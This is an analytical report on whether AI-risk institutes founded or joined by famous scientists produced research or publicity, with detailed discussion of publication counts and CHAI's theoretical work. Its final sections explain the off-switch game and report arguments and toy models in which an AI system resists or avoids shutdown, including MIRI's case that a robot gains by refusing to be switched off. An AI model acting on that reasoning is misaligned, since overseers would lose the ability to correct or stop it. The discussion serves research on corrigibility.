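# Did famous scientists' institutes and lab pivots on AI risk produce research or mainly attention?

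## Who made these moves, and what did they promise?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. The harm could come from misuse, when people use a capable system for destructive ends such as designing a weapon, or from loss of control, when a system pursues something its makers did not want and they can no longer stop or correct it. The worry is old. According to the University of Cambridge, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion", with machines producing ever more intelligent machines. For most of the next half-century, few scientists treated the risk as a subject for research.

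Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want. AI safety research is a broader term for any work meant to find, measure or reduce the harms just described. It includes technical research on how people build and test AI systems, and governance research on rules and institutions.

Since 2012 a handful of eminent scientists have founded institutes, redirected their labs or left their posts to work on these risks. The people who made and paid for these institutional moves expected a famous name to help. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the earliest of the institutes, granted in the University of Cambridge's announcement that talk of extinction by machine can seem like science fiction. But he thought that if the risks are real, it is more dangerous if they stay outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons". He believed an old and distinguished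 university could give them "prominence and academic respectability".

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, is a good example of the reluctance Price had in mind. In 2022 he took leave to work on alignment at OpenAI, one of the frontier companies (the firms that train the most capable general AI models). *OpenAI!*, the blog post announcing the leave, says that he had known of the people worried about AI risk since about 2005 and had kept his distance from them. He defended the delay by saying he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades while the scientific mainstream opposed it. If many able people reason like this, someone with standing has to take up the subject first. But his own story only partly supports that point, because he did not credit any eminent scientist's example. He said he had changed his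 mind because of the arrival of systems such as GPT-3, which writes text, and the theoretical groundwork of Paul Christiano, his former student.

A scientist's standing also attracts money. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes how Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur, came to Price's centre because he respected another of its founders, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, and then gave several million dollars to endow a professorship there. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, cited Stuart Russell's standing as one reason for funding him in 2016. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation in the field.

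Aaronson himself raised the possibility that OpenAI had hired him mainly to be able to point to his name. He said he couldn't prove otherwise, and that people would have to judge him by his work.

### The six cases

| Date | Who, and their prior fame | Form of the move | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Martin Rees, Astronomer Royal and former president of the Royal Society; Huw Price, Cambridge philosopher; Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | A new university centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge | A founding donation from Tallinn | To study technologies that might end the human species, and to make that study respectable |
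| 2014 | Max Tegmark, cosmologist at MIT, with Tallinn and others | A new nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI); Tegmark later turned his MIT research group towards AI as well | FLI gives grants itself, including about $340,000 to Russell by 2016 | To steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from extreme risks |
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook | A new university centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy | To work out how machines can learn what people want, and to train researchers |
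| June 2022 | Scott Aaronson, quantum computing theorist | Leave from his university to work at OpenAI | A post at OpenAI; later $1,650,000 over three years for a group in Austin | To find out what the theory of computation can contribute to alignment |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award | Resignation from Google | None | To speak freely about the dangers of AI |
| June 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, co-winner of the same award | A new nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal | About US$30 million from philanthropic donors | To build AI that is safe by design |

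The table makes these undertakings look somewhat more alike than they are. CSER's remit runs from engineered diseases to extreme climate change, so only part of what it publishes concerns AI. Its founders announced it before it had premises or long-term funding, so in Cambridge the publicity preceded the research. University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* says openly that the centre would draw on a small fraction of the university's intellectual resources and of the reputation earned by its past and present science.

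FLI funds and campaigns as much as it does research. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), published on FLI's website, congratulated Russell, who sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and whose earlier work FLI had funded.

Aaronson's leave was the most tentative of the moves. He planned to stay a year and did not yet know what he would work on, though he named some candidates. One was a theory of learning when a single wrong trial could be fatal. Another was what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how hard such explanations are to compute. He also wondered how a weaker agent might check the behaviour of a stronger one. He ended up staying two years, according to *Openness on OpenAI*, which he wrote in 2024 as the company was splitting up his team. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he then announced a grant to build a group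 of students and postdocs in Austin, partly as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems. Good Ventures lists the grant as $1,650,000 over three years.

Hinton's move was the simplest, as he announced no institute or research programme. He said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), he had shared the most prestigious award in computer science with Bengio and Yann LeCun, so he could expect people to listen.

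LawZero (2025) quotes Bengio as saying that his institute resulted from the new scientific course he took in 2023, after he recognised how fast private labs were advancing. The organisation began with more than 15 researchers and one main project, Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Developers could use such a system to monitor AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November 2026, describes how the monitor would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which is the most concrete of the six promises and the easiest to check.

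The same few backers appear repeatedly in these cases. Tallinn co-founded and funded CSER, helped found FLI and gave money to LawZero. FLI supported Russell and then Bengio, and Open Philanthropy supported Russell, Aaronson and Bengio. A small group of donors had already decided that the subject mattered, and they either looked for prominent people to take it up or welcomed them when they came, so the six cases are not independent tests of what a famous founder can do.

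### What CHAI's funder thought it was buying

Only CHAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, published its reasoning in any detail. It wrote in 2016 that the centre's main benefits would be establishing AI safety as a field and making it easier for researchers to learn about the topic and work on it. This is field-building, which means drawing people, money and legitimacy into a research area, as distinct from producing results in it. Open Philanthropy expected that some researchers who came across the centre would move into safety, and that those already committed could spend more time on the subject and do better work. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would give the topic a place in mainstream AI.

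These reasons include better research, but no particular result. The write-up lists topics that the centre "may focus on". One is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out a person's goals from what the person does. Another is how a machine should handle goals stated in terms that nobody has fully defined, such as "health". The list includes no criteria for judging progress on any of these topics.

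The grant-maker supported the plan by citing its impression, from an investigation still under way, that successful philanthropic efforts to build fields very often include new academic centres. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because new centres may be just as common in the efforts that failed, and the write-up has no figure for those.

Russell needed the money. He had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of it was already allocated or soon would be. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon.

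Open Philanthropy was then experimenting with recording numerical forecasts so it could later check its judgement. For this grant, it forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The one measure of success that CHAI's main funder wrote down in advance cannot show whether the centre produced substantive research, because both of its conditions concern size and standing. A centre could meet them without finding anything out, or fail them despite an important discovery if its budget was small. The spending condition was partly a test of fundraising, since the grant itself averaged only $1.1 million a year. The reputation condition is more relevant, because technical advisers presumably think well of a group whose papers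 they think well of. But a single favourable adviser was enough, and after only two years a centre under Russell would still owe much of its good name to his existing reputation. Two years is a short time for basic research, though, and a prediction about discoveries would have been much harder to score.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant to expand CHAI's research and its training of students. The grant was adjusted in April 2024 and now stands at $11,955,246 over five years. That is about $2.4 million a year from one donor, more than twice the yearly average of the first grant. It is also above the spending mark in the forecast, though it came well after the forecast's date had passed. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, but its published reasons don't show whether that was because of the findings or the growth of the field.

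### How much LawZero started with

Reports of LawZero's starting funding appear to conflict. Be Giant gives "$40 million from philanthropic backers", without naming the currency. Fortune (2025) and Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) both gave $30 million at the launch in June 2025. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, specifies that the lower figure is in US dollars.

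The gap is almost certainly due to currency. University of Toronto's *U of T startup Blue J Legal raises $167 million*, about an unrelated company, equates US$122 million with C$167 million, or about C$1.37 to the US dollar. At that rate, US$30 million is C$41 million, which a Canadian magazine would naturally round to 40. Later gifts are a less likely explanation, because LawZero (2025) put its total at just over US$35 million, including a Gates Foundation grant that August, and Be Giant ties its figure to the launch.

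In September 2026, according to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million for the organisation, about seven times what it began with. LawZero may end up with less. The two governments made this commitment before the date LawZero has set for showing a working product, based on a research plan and confidence in the person behind it.

### Results and awareness

The founders' promises were mixed, much like the funders' reasons. Russell told Conn that his group's work was already leading to "surprising new ideas for what safe AI systems might look like", and that he hoped to start training the researchers who would carry it forward. CSER promised that its first large research project, which ran from 2015 to 2018, would produce scientific papers and establish good practice. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* shows that CSER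 also promised to "greatly expand" the number of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew of the problem. Some years later, the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to the British government's assessment of university research, credited the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with making governments and companies pay more attention.

Two of the six promised only one of these things. Hinton offered to speak out, so it would be unfair to criticize him for a lack of papers. Aaronson offered research, with modest aims. He hoped to learn some new things, do some interesting work and write some papers about it.

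The other four promised both findings and awareness, and an institute can deliver one without the other. Did these institutes produce findings that other researchers built on and developers put into practice? Did the attention they drew change what governments, companies or other scientists did?

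## How can research be told from attention, and what do publication counts show?

It helps to judge an institute's results by output (what it publishes), uptake (what other researchers build on) and use (what developers put into practice). An institute can publish many papers that nobody reads, and a paper cited by thousands of people may never change how anyone builds an AI system. Press interviews and meetings with ministers don't count as any of the three. They may do good in other ways, but a famous scientist can get them without having found anything new, so they show only that people wanted to hear the founder.

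### How each level can mislead

Measuring an institute's output requires a list of papers and a rule for deciding which ones belong to it, and either can make the output look larger than it is. A lab that has spent years making image-recognition systems more reliable can start calling this work AI safety without changing it, and can relabel work that makes models more capable in the same way. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how safe a model is, with their general ability. Across dozens of models, many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A team could therefore raise its score on such a test simply by building a more capable model, then publish the improvement as safety research. An institute can also list papers by professors at other universities who have only a loose tie to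 it.

Citations are the usual evidence that other researchers have used a paper, but they rise with the author's fame. Researchers are more likely to come across a paper with Stuart Russell's name on it than the same paper by an unknown student. Many citations also appear only in an opening paragraph that lists well-known works to show that the subject matters. A later paper that reuses the method or tests the claim is much better evidence, but a citation total counts both kinds equally.

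Only developers can provide good evidence that research was used, in their technical reports, code or public statements, and they have little reason to record where an idea came from. Successful work can also drop out of the safety literature. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer, used to be a safety topic. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice in machine learning. Someone counting safety papers could have missed the technique just as companies were adopting it.

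### The 2020 database

Riedel and Deibel (2020), who were not AI specialists, made an early attempt to measure output in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, to help donors assess organisations. They aimed for near-complete coverage of traditionally formatted work, such as papers, books and reports, from 17 organisations with a stated interest in safety, including CHAI, CSER and FLI. They found about 360 items from 2016 to 2020. CHAI was one of the four largest contributors of technical work, along with DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

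The database also shows how easily a trend can change direction. Technical papers from the safety organisations fell by about a third between 2019 and 2020, and the fall affected all four of the largest contributors. With wider rules for what to include, the fall shrinks and then becomes a rise:

| Technical safety work counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional formats, from the safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
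| Traditional formats, from any organisation | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts and other web pages included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that papers from outside the safety organisations rose from 19 to 32. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in the first row. They considered the pandemic, a shift towards blog posts, and delays before organisations learned of their own researchers' newest papers, but found no convincing explanation. They therefore warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data, and decided not to track how individual organisations changed over time. The fall in the first row does not show that CHAI was losing momentum.

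They also compared the organisations by total citations, splitting the credit for each paper equally among the organisations behind it. The totals were so uneven that they had to enlarge part of the chart to make the smaller organisations visible. They called the drawbacks of this measure "massive". They thought citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and noted that the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those about self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking. The software that collected the citations also recorded no dates, so a paper from 2016 had four more years to gather citations than one from 2020.

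The rule for crediting an organisation was generous. A paper counted for CHAI if an author listed CHAI as an affiliation or thanked it for funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit in Berkeley, scored poorly because it had decided not to publish its research by default. The count is therefore an unfair measure of MIRI's effort, but it seems a roughly accurate measure of how much work outsiders could build on.

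### Which papers count as safety work?

Within hours of publication, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected in the comments that the list favoured big names. He pointed to two papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. One introduced a test of how well image-recognition systems cope with blurred or noisy pictures, and the other, AugMix, described a way to train systems to cope better. The database included AugMix, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but left out the test paper, which had none. The test paper had four times as many citations as AugMix and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought that this bias hurt junior doctoral students most. He said he was biased himself, because he had worked with some of the people concerned.

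Riedel replied that the list favoured safety organisations of any size, especially small ones, because they answered his emails. He defended his selection rule, which excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI. He now thought this rule should have excluded all of Hendrycks's work, however good it was.

Steinhardt answered that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers on the list would fail the same test, though he thought they were great papers. He suspected that a rule about motives ends up relying on an organisation's brand. Riedel accepted much of this and said he would drop most of the DeepMind papers in question. He would also lean towards removing any CHAI papers that turned out to be inconsistent with the rule. CHAI's place among the four largest contributors therefore depended partly on how leniently two volunteers had applied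 their own rule.

Steinhardt also gave a hypothetical example about verification, which means proving mathematically that a neural network will behave as intended. If a few people at MIRI worked on it and academics ignored them, he said, their papers would surely get into the database. In reality, two early papers had shown promising approaches and many academics had followed, so the subject looked like ordinary machine learning and its founding papers risked exclusion. The rule would therefore favour work that academics ignored over work that they took up. Riedel said that in such a case he would leave out the MIRI papers too. He conceded that he recognises papers more easily when they openly mention transformative AI, and that this could mislead a non-expert.

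Without some test of purpose, the database would have included most research on reliable machine learning, and donors would have learned nothing from it about safety organisations. But the test favours institutes with a famous mission, because readers give their papers the benefit of the doubt. The fair approach is to apply one rule to every paper without looking at the author's affiliation, and that takes more expertise than Riedel and Deibel had.

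Later counts often select papers partly by institution. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends its collection of safety papers with work from a list of organisations that includes CHAI. This is reasonable for mapping a field, but it would be circular to cite the resulting total as evidence that CHAI does safety research. Keyword searches avoid that problem but can be too broad. In its first stage, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) labels a paper about language models as safety and reliability research if the title or abstract contains any word from a long list that includes "testing" and "evaluation", and few papers about language models use neither word.

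Rankings also depend on how credit for a paper is divided. *Real-World Gaps* credits each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, so a centre with two of ten authors gets a fifth of the credit. Riedel and Deibel would have given the same centre half if only one other organisation took part.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the largest recent count of conference papers, ranks organisations in two ways, with different results. It used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, and the model classed 2,328 of them as safety research. By lead organisation, the top three are MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, with 48 papers; Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, with 46; and Google DeepMind, with 42. If a paper counts for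 any organisation with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Mila's high place in the first ranking is partly due to a looser rule for universities and nonprofits. Some papers that Mila members had only co-authored or mentored counted as Mila's, while a company had to have led the work.

### CHAI's 32 papers

The same difficulties come up inside a single centre. Russell (2023) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that CHAI's student researchers had published 32 papers in the twelve months to April 2023. The publication lists that follow have 11 entries for graduate students and 13 for Russell. One paper, about beating superhuman Go programs, appears twice on Russell's list, and another appears on both lists. The lists therefore contain at most 22 distinct papers with student authors. They may be a selection, but a reader cannot use them to check the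 figure of 32.

Another 16 entries belong to research fellows and to affiliates, most of whom work elsewhere. They include a method for diagnosing hepatitis B and a software package for evolutionary game theory. Russell's "journal articles" include a piece in *Nature* calling for a ban on AI weapons, which is advocacy. Without the duplicates and one untitled entry, the lists contain 37 works. A selection of Russell's media appearances and articles for the same period also has 37 entries.

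Open Philanthropy's second grant comes to about $2.4 million a year. Dividing this by 32 papers gives a rough cost of $75,000 a paper, but the figure depends on which works are counted. It is $109,000 with the 22 papers on the two lists and $65,000 with all 37 works.

None of these figures means much. The numerator leaves out other funding. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university groups, mostly to build and run a computing cluster for CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* records another $500,000 over two years for interns. CHAI also had other donors, and the US National Science Foundation paid for a workshop. The numerator may also be too large. It assumes that CHAI spent a five-year total evenly, though nobody knows whether it did, and Open Philanthropy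 changed that total in 2024, after the year in question.

The paper count is also incomplete. The count of 32 includes only students' papers, so it leaves out faculty papers without a student author. The grant was also meant to pay for training, and four CHAI students finished their doctorates that year. Most importantly, the ratio counts all papers equally, so a centre could halve its cost per paper by splitting each result into two publications.

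### Reviewers who read the papers

Two reviewers tried to go beyond publication counts by reading the work and giving donors an opinion of it. Their last reviews of these institutes date from 2021, so they are out of date. Every year from 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous reviewer called Larks assessed safety organisations and tried to compare what each produced with what it spent, as a financial analyst might.

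Larks thought CHAI engaged with mainstream academic research better than many other safety organisations did. The drawback was that some of its work had little to do with the most extreme risks. CHAI and its associates produced so much that Larks covered only the papers that looked most interesting, and admitted that this understated CHAI's output more than anyone else's. According to Larks, CHAI spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic held it back, and planned to spend about $1.75 million in 2022. If it kept to that plan, the 32 student papers cost about $55,000 each. This calculation uses CHAI's spending rather than its grant because, on paper, the grant was paying out faster than CHAI was spending.

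Larks called one CSER paper excellent. It examined whether European competition law would allow AI companies to cooperate on safety. Larks had not read the centre's work on other risks, and in the 2021 review also warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation covered. These are the opinions of one well-informed person, and another reader could have chosen different papers. But Larks explained what each paper argued and where the argument seemed weak, so readers could dispute specific points.

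Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tested how far he could quantify the impact of such organisations and produced no numerical estimate for any of them. For CSER, he skimmed the past research of the people listed on its website. He judged about 5 to be "aligned", meaning that they shared his priorities about the long-term future, and about 14 to be unaligned or unproductive, and he was unsure of 4. He labelled this as his own view and reported that commenters found it "almost unfairly subjective". His tally is weak evidence against CSER, since much of its remit lies outside AI.

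Sempere was uncertain about FLI as well. Its website named nine team members, five of whom listed other affiliations, and colleagues had told him that FLI was less an organisation than a name people sometimes worked under. He also noticed that many of these organisations had attracted prestigious advisers, so he could infer less from a famous name on a board.

Headcounts have the same weakness as paper counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 full-time staff. A researcher who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI.

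### How large is safety research?

Judging an institute's output also requires a field to compare it with. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, publishes the broadest estimates. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, staff labelled articles by hand, and a computer model trained on those labels then classified a very large collection of English-language articles. The definition is deliberately broad, covering alignment as well as biased algorithms, explanations of what a system has done, and protection against malicious inputs.

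The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles overall. The latest citation average for the whole field is a year older and comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which estimated that there were about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. In the previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, safety articles averaged 33. The drop does not necessarily mean that the work got worse, since a fast-growing field has many recent papers that few people have had time to cite.

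Even with these large datasets, the results depend on the method. The American share of safety articles was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. Each edition covers six years, five of which overlap with the previous edition, so the research itself can hardly have changed that quickly. Better data probably explains part of the drop, because ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work.

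The University of California, Berkeley, has 412 articles in the newest data, the sixth-highest number of any organisation, with an average of 84.4 citations each. About 21% of its safety articles are among the most cited tenth of the field, compared with 21% for Stanford, 20% for Carnegie Mellon and 19% for MIT. Berkeley therefore looks like other leading computer science universities on this measure, with no visible effect of CHAI. Any such effect would be hard to see, though, because CHAI is a small part of Berkeley and ETO's definition is so wide.

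ETO's rules also leave out some of these founders' work, because they exclude research agendas and articles on public policy are less likely to qualify. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell and Max Tegmark published with Daniel Dewey in 2015, would not count, however many people it influenced. Much of CSER's work on governance would probably not count either.

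The measured size of the field in a single year depends almost entirely on who counts the papers. For 2019, the conference count has 9 safety papers, while Riedel and Deibel counted 92 technical ones in traditional formats. ETO's estimate for 2018 to 2023 averages 7,500 articles a year, though 2019 was presumably below that average. An institute publishing 30 papers a year would produce more than three times the conference count's 2019 total, but only 0.4% of ETO's yearly average.

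### What the counts can settle

Publication counts can show whether an institute was active and roughly how active. By almost any counting rule, CHAI published research steadily, so the claim that it produced only publicity is false. Counts can also disprove some inflated claims about an institute's share of the field. In the conference data, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list. For 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had such a link. Even allowing for the links that the search missed, which the researchers put at about 10%, most of the growth came from elsewhere. No institute with a famous founder can therefore claim to produce most safety research today, though its founder may have helped persuade others to start.

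Citations can support the narrower claim that researchers noticed the work. This evidence is most convincing when the work is compared with papers of the same age on the same topic, and when the famous founder is not an author.

Someone has to read a paper to judge whether its result is new, whether it holds up, and whether it bears on catastrophic risk. Language models have not yet removed that need. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that its researchers considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk, but gave up because the models judged it poorly and even human judgements sometimes conflicted. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former financial trader who was new to the field had Anthropic's model Claude summarise and score almost 4,000 papers, but he advised readers not to rely much on the scores. He also thought that most of the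 papers were not substantive. That is a newcomer's impression, but it is a fair warning that a long publication list might contain little of substance.

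## What did Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley find out?

CHAI set out to change the assumptions on which researchers build AI. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, an account of the centre's first four years, described the aim as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that people can still control when they match or exceed human decision-making. He saw the obstacle as what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that the objective is complete and correct. His main example was social media, where companies had their software maximise users' "engagement", which he believed drove people towards extremes.

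In CHAI's alternative, the machine's goal is to help people bring about the future they prefer, but it is explicitly uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence of it. Most of the centre's best-known theoretical work is about what follows from these assumptions.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the idea its mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell was one of his advisers and a co-author. They posted the paper in June 2016, two months before Berkeley announced CHAI, so CHAI's central idea slightly predates the centre itself.

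The centre's researchers began with two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a machine that adopted the goals it inferred from watching someone make coffee would try to get coffee for itself. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the usual method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone teaching a machine to make coffee would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

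Their solution was a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. It works as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a goal. The human knows the goal. The robot knows only how likely each possible goal was beforehand.
2. Both players see the situation, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and the hidden goal.
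4. Each sees what the other did. The robot revises its beliefs about the goal, the situation changes, and they play another round.

Because the players share one reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without either behaviour being programmed in. In the paper's example, the human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this, and that began with all preferences equally likely, would conclude that she probably much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 but can signal that she values the two almost equally. A robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each,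 worth 50.

So a person who acts perfectly for her own purposes can still teach a robot badly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on learning by watching. If every action that is best for one goal is also best for a second goal, seeing such an action can never make the robot certain of the first goal. In the office-supplies game, someone who wants only paperclips will make two, but someone who is indifferent might do the same. If the robot starts out thinking the two types are equally likely, and the indifferent person picks at random among her three options, one demonstration raises its confidence that the person wants only paperclips to just 75%.

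The 2016 paper also showed that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to solving a problem with a single decision-maker, who needs to track only the current situation and the robot's beliefs about the goal. That made the problem much easier than the general case, though still very hard. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, in which an assistant does not know a person's goal, but they treated the person as part of the assistant's surroundings, so their model could not explain why the person would teach the assistant.

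### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The researchers asked whether the machine's uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

In their game, the robot has a possible action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what the action is worth to her.

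Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The table shows what each choice yields on average.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a human who errs 30% of the time | +7 | −6 | 5.7 |

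If the human never errs, the robot does best by deferring to her, because she stops only bad actions. The off switch therefore helps the robot even though it is already 90% confident that its action is good. If she errs 30% of the time, the robot does better by acting without asking. She still blocks most bad actions, but these are rare, and she also blocks 30% of the good ones.

In general, let *U* be the value of the action to the human and π(*U*) the probability that she allows it. The robot defers when

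E[π(*U*) × *U*] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. When acting beats switching off, the condition says that the harm the human prevents must be at least as large as the benefit she blocks. In the example, a human with error rate *e* prevents 2(1 − *e*) of harm and blocks 9*e* of benefit, so the robot defers only if she errs less than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%.

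Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also studied a human who errs less often when more is at stake, a more favourable assumption than a flat 30% error rate. If such a person wrongly blocks the good action 30% of the time, she wrongly allows the more serious bad one only about 16% of the time. Deferring then yields about 6.0, still less than 7.

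The researchers thought it was sometimes right for a robot not to defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also found that designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is safe to switch off but useless. The loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

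This is a real theoretical result. It gives a precise reason why uncertainty could make a machine accept correction, and identifies two conditions for this, that the robot is unsure and that the human usually knows best. But it covers only a single decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. The paper lists repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model as future work.

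### What if the designers make a mistake?

The best-known objection came from Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey pointed out that people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, such as an error by the designers. He built small games in which the robot has a 10% chance of containing a programming error. The error flips a sign in the formula the robot uses to work out how its actions affect the human, so in some situations the robot counts a large loss as a large gain.

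The hidden goal takes one of two values with equal probability, and the error does serious harm under only one of them, so in 5% of games the faulty robot takes an action that lowers the human's result by 50. This reduces her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so she loses on average whatever she does. Telling the robot to shut down doesn't help. The robot is still uncertain about her goal and listens to her, but under its faulty formula the harmful action looks best for either goal. Nothing she does can correct this, because the possibilities the robot considers don't include the true one.

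Carey then tried a robot that must obey a shutdown command whatever it believes, and the human's average result became positive again, at 0.9. But in a further version the robot could avoid the places where the command worked, and the faulty robot did so. He tried to fix this by rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a sound robot switched itself off. With a carefully balanced one, the outcome depended on whether avoiding the button had a tiny disadvantage or a tiny advantage.

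CHAI accepted Carey's objection. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey that the centre counts among its outputs, Critch and Krueger (2020) cite Carey as showing that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Russell wrote in the 2020 report that the off-switch result "does not fully resolve the issue". A machine with the wrong starting beliefs could become convinced that it already knew exactly what people wanted, and then resist shutdown. He claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss in technical terms. That seems fair, since Carey could state his objection so exactly only because the original paper had set out its assumptions.

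A second objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's group at MIRI, is called "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that drew replies from both Russell and Yudkowsky, explains it with a robot that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and someone reaches for the off switch. It now knows that blue paperclips were wrong, but not which of the other two is right. CHAI argues that the robot should let itself be switched off, because people will pursue their real goal better than it could by guessing.

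MIRI replies that the robot would do better to refuse to shut down, keep studying people until it has settled the question, and then pursue whatever it has concluded. The robot defers only because people know something it doesn't, and it can learn it without giving up control. A robot that expects to learn enough later therefore has a reason to resist being switched off now.

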